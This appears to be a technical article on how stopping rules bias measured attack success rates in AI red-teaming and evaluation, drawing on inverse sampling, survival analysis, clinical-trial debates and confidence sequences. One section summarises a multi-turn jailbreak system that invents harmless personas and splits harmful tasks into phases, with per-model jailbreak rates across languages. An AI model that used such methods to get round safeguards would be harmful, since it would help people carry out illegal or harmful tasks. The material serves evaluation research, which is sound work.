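Red-teamers attack an agent to find out what makes it misbehave. They often try one attack after another on the same task and stop when one works, so their own rule, rather than a monitor, ends the test. Each attempt may be a complete episode, but the number of attempts depends on how the agent behaved, which can bias the measured attack success rate.

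### Averaging one over the number of attempts

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before, and the tester stops at the first success. If that takes *N* attempts, the success rate on the task is 1/*N*, and it seems natural to average this number over many tasks. The probability that *N* equals *n* is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, because *n* − 1 failures must come before the success. The average is therefore

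E[1/*N*] = *p* × [1 + (1 − *p*)/2 + (1 − *p*)²/3 + …] = −*p* ln *p* / (1 − *p*)

The last step uses the series −ln(1 − *x*) = *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/3 + …, with *x* = 1 − *p*.

A true attack success rate of 10 per cent appears as 25.6 per cent on average, and 20 per cent appears as 40.2 per cent. The estimates are too high because an early success raises a task's score more than a late one lowers it. At a true rate of 10 per cent, the expected number of attempts is 10, which gives a score of 0.10. A success on the first attempt raises the score to 1, but a success on the 20th lowers it only to 0.05.

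The more vulnerable agent still looks worse, but only 1.6 times as vulnerable instead of twice. The ranking can reverse if testers use a different stopping rule for each agent. An agent with a true rate of 10 per cent, tested as above, looks worse than an agent with a true rate of 20 per cent that testers attacked a fixed number of times.

### Wald's identity and Haldane's estimator

The simplest repair is to divide all successes by all attempts. It relies on *Wald's identity*:

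E[number of successes] = *p* × E[number of attempts]

This identity holds for any stopping time with a finite average number of attempts. The tester decides whether to make attempt *i* before seeing its result, so attempt *i* adds *p* × P(*N* ≥ *i*) successes on average. The probabilities P(*N* ≥ *i*) add up to E[*N*], so the expected number of successes is *p* × E[*N*].

With few tasks, the ratio of total successes to total attempts is still slightly too high on average. If the true rate is 10 per cent and the tester stops at the first success on each of ten tasks, the ratio averages 11.0 per cent. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that (*m* − 1)/(*n* − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the rate when sampling continues until the *m*th success, which occurs on trial *n*. The tester can treat the ten tasks as one sequence that ends at the tenth success and report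 9/(*n* − 1).

Haldane recommended this kind of sampling, called *inverse sampling*, because it takes larger samples when the event is rarer. His example in *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (1945) is counting blood cells. A count of 1,000 cells gives 20 ± 1.3 per cent for a common type, which is more precise than many purposes need, but 1 ± 0.31 per cent for a rare one, which is too imprecise to rule out 2 per cent. Sampling until there are 20 successes takes about 100 trials at a rate of 20 per cent and 2,000 at 1 per cent, and the standard error is roughly a fifth of the rate in both cases.

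These repairs assume that *p* is the same for every task. Suppose attacks succeed 50 per cent of the time on half of the tasks and 5 per cent on the other half, an average of 27.5 per cent. If testing stops at the first success on each task, one task of each kind takes an average of 2 + 20 = 22 attempts to produce two successes, so the pooled rate is about 9.1 per cent. A tester who wants the average over tasks can count only the first attempt on each task. The tester can also continue each task to its second success and score it 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of attempts on that task. This is Haldane's estimator with *m* = 2, and it is less noisy but requires more attempts.

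If the attacker learns from earlier refusals, *p* also changes between attempts. The tester should then report the hazard at each attempt instead of a single rate.

### Exhausted budgets

Testers also give up after a fixed number of attempts. *A Theory of Truncated Inverse Sampling* (2008) studies this combination of a target and a cap. With a cap of ten, a task on which no attack worked is censored at ten attempts. Since the cap is an administrative stop, the tester can add the task's ten failures to the total number of attempts.

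| Method, with at most ten attempts per task | True rate 10% | True rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 1/*N*, unbroken tasks scored 0 | 23.5% | 39.5% |
| Average of 1/*N*, unbroken tasks dropped | 36.1% | 44.2% |
| Successes over attempts, unbroken tasks dropped | 21.5% | 26.3% |
| Successes over attempts, all tasks | 10.0% | 20.0% |

Evaluators can also report the share of tasks on which some attack worked within the budget, here 65.1 per cent for one agent and 89.3 per cent for the other. This is a sensible estimand, but agents should be compared on equal budgets. With only five attempts per task, the more vulnerable agent would score 67.2 per cent, almost the same as the less vulnerable agent scores with ten.

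### Time to the first jailbreak

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies survival analysis to multi-turn red-teaming. Its system, STING, tries to get agents to help with illegal or harmful tasks over several turns. One model invents a harmless-looking persona and divides the task into phases. A second model talks to the agent, and two judges check for refusals and completed phases. A *jailbreak* means the agent completed every phase.

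The tasks come from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, which has 44 behaviours in four wordings each, or 176 prompts. For each prompt, STING tries up to ten strategies of up to ten turns each and stops at the first jailbreak. Time is the number of strategies tried, and a prompt without a jailbreak is censored at ten.

The *discovery function* Dis(*s*) is the share of prompts broken by strategy *s*, or one minus the survival function. Talokar and colleagues estimate it with Kaplan–Meier and summarise the curve in a single number, the *restricted mean jailbreak discovery*:

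RMJD(10) = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(10)

Two agents that each break on 60 per cent of prompts have the same final success rate, but their RMJDs can differ. The RMJD is 6.0 for an agent whose breaks all come at the first strategy and 0.6 for one whose breaks all come at the tenth.

The table shows the results in English. The harm score measures how many of AgentHarm's checks the agent passed, such as whether it used the right tools in the right order.

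| Agent | Harm score, single prompt | Harm score, up to 5 strategies | Harm score, up to 10 strategies | Prompts broken within 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 29% |

With single prompts, Gemini looks the most harmful of the five, but with STING it comes third. This comparison changes two things at once, because STING adds conversation turns and takes the best score from several strategies. Comparing STING with X-Teaming, an attack system designed for chatbots, is fairer because both had up to five strategies. X-Teaming's harm scores ranged from 2.2 to 27.0.

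Talokar and colleagues also tested three of the agents in six other languages, using a Cox model to compare the hazard of a jailbreak on the same behaviour with that in English. The hazard for Qwen3-Next was lower in Telugu than in English (95 per cent confidence interval for the hazard ratio, 0.44 to 0.74), while the hazard for Gemini was higher in Urdu than in English (1.18 to 2.08). Less widely used languages therefore weren't consistently riskier.

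Attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded for 44 per cent of prompts in English and for 77 per cent in at least one of the seven languages. But testing in seven languages also means trying up to 70 strategies instead of ten, so a tester would have to run seven rounds in English too to isolate the effect of switching languages.

### Failures after the first success

The harm score for each prompt is the highest score among the strategies that ran. An agent that gives in to the first strategy is scored on that one alone, while an agent that resists is scored on ten. The score may therefore understate the harm done by agents that give in early.

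This could explain part of an odd result for GPT-5.1. When the prompts named the tools to use, its harm score rose from 31.4 to 36.7, but the share of prompts that led to a jailbreak fell from 49.8 to 38.6 per cent. With fewer early jailbreaks, more strategies ran, so the maximum harm score had more chances to rise. Talokar and colleagues suggest another reason: some agents complete phases from their own knowledge without calling tools, which counts as a jailbreak but earns a low harm score. The margins of error are also wide, at 7 to 10 points on each figure.

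A first-success rule can also make two agents look different when they are equally prone to severe failures. Suppose each attack on agents C and D has a 2 per cent chance of causing a severe failure, such as deleting a database. The chance of a minor failure, such as revealing a file name, is 18 per cent for C and 3 per cent for D. With ten attacks on every task, both agents would fail severely on 18.3 per cent of tasks. If the tester instead stops at the first failure of either kind, they would record severe failures on 8.9 per cent of C's tasks and 16.1 per cent of D's. C looks safer because minor failures end more of its tests before a severe failure can occur.

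Dividing severe failures by attempts gives the correct rate of 2 per cent for both agents. But if an attacker can use a revealed file name to reach the database, the tester has to continue past the minor failure to find the severe one.

### Skipping samples in Inspect

Inspect's early-stopping feature skips whole samples, or repeat runs of a sample (called epochs), based on earlier results. UK AISI suggests using it to stop repeating a task once the results are consistent, or to concentrate on tasks near the limit of a model's ability. Before each run, Inspect calls a function written by the tester, which can return an instruction to skip that run. The log lists every skipped sample and can include a reason and other details.

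Ending a task's repeat runs when the results agree can exaggerate differences between agents. Suppose the tester runs each task twice, adds three more runs if the results disagree, and averages the tasks' scores. An agent that succeeds 20 per cent of the time on every task scores 14.2 per cent on average, and one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time scores 85.8 per cent. A task that starts with two failures keeps a score of 0, while a task with mixed results gets more runs, which tend to move its score towards the true rate. Using only the first two runs of every task removes the bias.

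When a stopping rule skips whole tasks, it changes the mix of tasks being scored. Suppose an agent solves 90 per cent of 50 easy tasks and 10 per cent of 50 hard ones, so it solves half overall. If the rule skips 40 of the easy tasks because the first few went well, the agent solves 14 of the remaining 60, or 23.3 per cent. Giving each remaining easy task a weight of 5 restores the correct 50 per cent if the rule chose which easy tasks to skip at random.

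UK AISI's example code skips each run with probability one half, regardless of the results, so the skipping causes no bias. A tester with a more selective rule can log each sample's probability of running so that an analyst can weight the samples later.

### Clinical trials stopped early for benefit

Testers may also end a whole evaluation once one agent looks clearly better. Medical researchers similarly end a trial early when a drug seems to work so well that continuing to give some patients a placebo would be unethical.

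*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same 63 questions that didn't stop early. On average, the relative risk (the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it) in the trials that stopped early was 0.71 times that in the others (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the other trials found a 20 per cent reduction in risk, the trials that stopped early would typically report a 43 per cent reduction.

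For 39 of the 63 questions, the trials that were not stopped early showed no significant benefit when combined. The gap in estimated benefit between stopped trials and the others was largest when a trial stopped with fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths. Trials often stop with fewer than that. *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* reviewed 143 such trials and found a median of 66 events. A formal stopping rule made no clear difference to the gap once Bassler and colleagues accounted for the number of events.

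Suppose two agents' true harm rates differ by 5 percentage points. Halfway through an evaluation, the measured gap has a standard error of 5 points, and the tester stops if that gap exceeds 10 points.

| Evaluations | Share | Average measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped halfway | 15.9% | 12.6 points |
| Ran to the end | 84.1% | 4.3 points |
| All, weighted equally | 100% | 5.6 points |
| All, weighted by number of episodes | 100% | 5.0 points |

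The last row is exactly right because of Wald's identity.

Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010) replied in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* that comparing trials that stopped early with those that did not is a logical error, because each trial's own results determined its group. In the example, this means comparing 12.6 with 4.3, although the true value is 5.0. Goodman, Donald Berry and Wittes added that bias is a property of a procedure, not of a selected set of results. They argued that excluding the trials that stopped early would bias an average more than including them.

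Guyatt, Bassler and Montori replied that the exaggeration remained when they compared the trials that stopped early with all trials together, though the ratio was then 0.85. They also argued that publication bias would make this second comparison understate the exaggeration.

Other critics accepted that the estimates are too high but disputed that stopping is often wrong. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming pointed out that statistical methods can correct the estimate, while continuing a trial may lead to deaths. Korn, Freidlin and Mooney described three cancer trials whose large effects agreed with other evidence. Guyatt, Bassler and Montori replied that the ratio for all cancer and blood disease trials in the review was 0.75.

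A tester who sees only one evaluation that stopped early should expect the gap it measured to be exaggerated, but an analyst who combines many evaluations should still include it. Both need to know why the evaluation ended. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, recommends that researchers report why any trial stopped early and states that stopping at a planned sample size is unlikely to cause bias.

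### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. If a tester checks the interval at five evenly spaced points while comparing two equally safe agents, the chance that at least one check wrongly shows a difference is about 14 per cent, and this chance approaches 100 per cent as the number of checks grows without limit.

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals *C*₁, *C*₂, … that satisfies

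P(θ is in *C*ₙ for every *n*) ≥ 1 − δ

where θ is the true value and δ is the permitted chance of error. The tester can therefore stop at any time, for any reason based on the results so far. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version for scores between 0 and 1. It divides the permitted error among all sample sizes and adds a margin *b*ₙ on either side of the average:

δₙ = 6δ/(π²*n*²)

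*b*ₙ = √[ln(2/δₙ)/(2*n*)]

The δₙ add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. With δ = 0.05, the margin after 1,000 episodes is 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the same kind of bound with a sample size fixed in advance. Distinguishing agent A's harm rate of 14.0 per cent from agent B's 10.1 per cent with the wider bound would take about 34,000 unstopped episodes per agent.

Betting gives narrower intervals. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes a gambler who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that attacks succeed 10 per cent of the time, and the gambler suspects 30 per cent. The gambler starts with 1 unit, which each success multiplies by 3 (0.3/0.1) and each failure by about 0.78 (0.7/0.9). If the hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at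 most 1 in 20. Three successes in a row give 27 units, which passes the 20-unit threshold and rejects the 10 per cent rate. Repeating this test for every possible rate and keeping the rates that are not rejected produces a confidence sequence.

### Uses in AI evaluation

AI evaluators often try to test a model on fewer questions. *CELEUS* (2026) predicts the score on every question, runs the questions where the prediction seems least reliable, and corrects the total using the inverse of each question's selection probability. The method resembles a doubly robust estimate and requires every remaining question to have some minimum chance of selection. It reached the target precision with 54 to 62 per cent fewer questions than the methods it was compared with.

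*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) found that picking questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than adaptive rules. If a rule rarely selects some questions, those questions need large weights, so the gambler has to bet cautiously and the interval shrinks slowly.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) lets auditors choose their next test case freely and stop when they like. Because auditors look for difficult cases, the results can't show average performance, but they can show that the system performs below a required level on some sizeable group of inputs. An auditor can report this failure as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but can't declare a pass before using up a preset budget, because the next case might still reveal a weakness.

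The adaptive auditing method was tested on software that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The software agreed with human annotators in 88 per cent of 2,268 comparisons, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 per cent across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In tests with artificially weakened models, auditors with fixed plans often passed flawed systems, so the value of a pass as evidence depends on how well the auditor finds failures.

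Other work applies sequential methods to checking agents' outputs (*E-valuator* (2025)) and identifying the best few models (*Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (2026)).

Confidence sequences don't correct the average when testing stops, which still tends to be too extreme. They also don't correct for stops within episodes. If a tester drops the episodes that the monitor stopped, more data only narrows the intervals around the misleading rates for A and B.
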